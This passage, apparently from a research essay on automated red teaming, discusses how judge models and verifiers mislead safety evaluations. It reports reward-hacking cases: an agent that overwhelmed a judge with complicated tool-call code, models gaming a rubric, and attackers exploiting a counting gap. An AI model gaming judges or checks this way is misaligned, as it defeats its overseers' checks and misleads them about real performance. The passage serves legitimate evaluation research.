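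*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, generalizes this problem. It defines hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training on approval makes matters worse because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A judge model trained to match human ratings of failed attacks could inherit the raters' flawed judgement.

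Rating a failed attack is easier to check than most of the tasks Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, because the rating is a prediction. If highly rated kinds of attack later succeed no more often than others, the verifier's records will show that the judge was wrong. Their argument is stronger when a red team finds nothing and a developer treats this as evidence of safety, because no verifier confirms that the red team's decisions were good. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, which looks like a well-defined task, involves decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to interpret what happened.

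They also warn against counting related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a certain weakness. Five independent searches would all miss it only 17% of the time. But if all five use the same judge, and that judge rates this kind of weakness poorly, the chance that they all miss it could be close to the 70% for a single search. Five empty results would be more informative if the searches used different judges and one used no judge.

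### When the verifier is wrong

A program's verdict can be wrong too. Arunkumar and colleagues removed one rule from their access-control program to imitate an outdated check, and 10% of its decisions changed. An injection check with an outdated list of approved addresses would consistently confirm failures that did not happen.

The harm that false successes do in training depends on their share of accepted attempts. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of a model's accepted answers were false at the start, its answers became less correct throughout training while its acceptance rate rose. When a tenth were false at the start, correctness and acceptance rates both rose. A red team can easily start with half of its accepted attempts false, because even a very accurate check can accept as many false successes as real ones when real ones are rare.

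Verifiers that combine programs with judges can also be exploited through the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls. This overwhelmed the judge model that handled the less exact checks, and it accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped the exploit. Even correct checking can reward the wrong behaviour if the definition of success is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models improved on a rubric applied by strong judges, but the same class of judges preferred the untrained model's answers when comparing them without the rubric. The rubric had left out qualities such as concision and factual precision. GPT-Red's attackers exploited a similar gap in a program by getting Chinese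 characters counted as banned symbols.

Findings can still be wrong under a verified reward, but confirmed failures are few enough for people to read and recheck. A judge's mistaken partial credit is harder to notice afterwards, because it mainly keeps the attacker from ever trying certain attacks.
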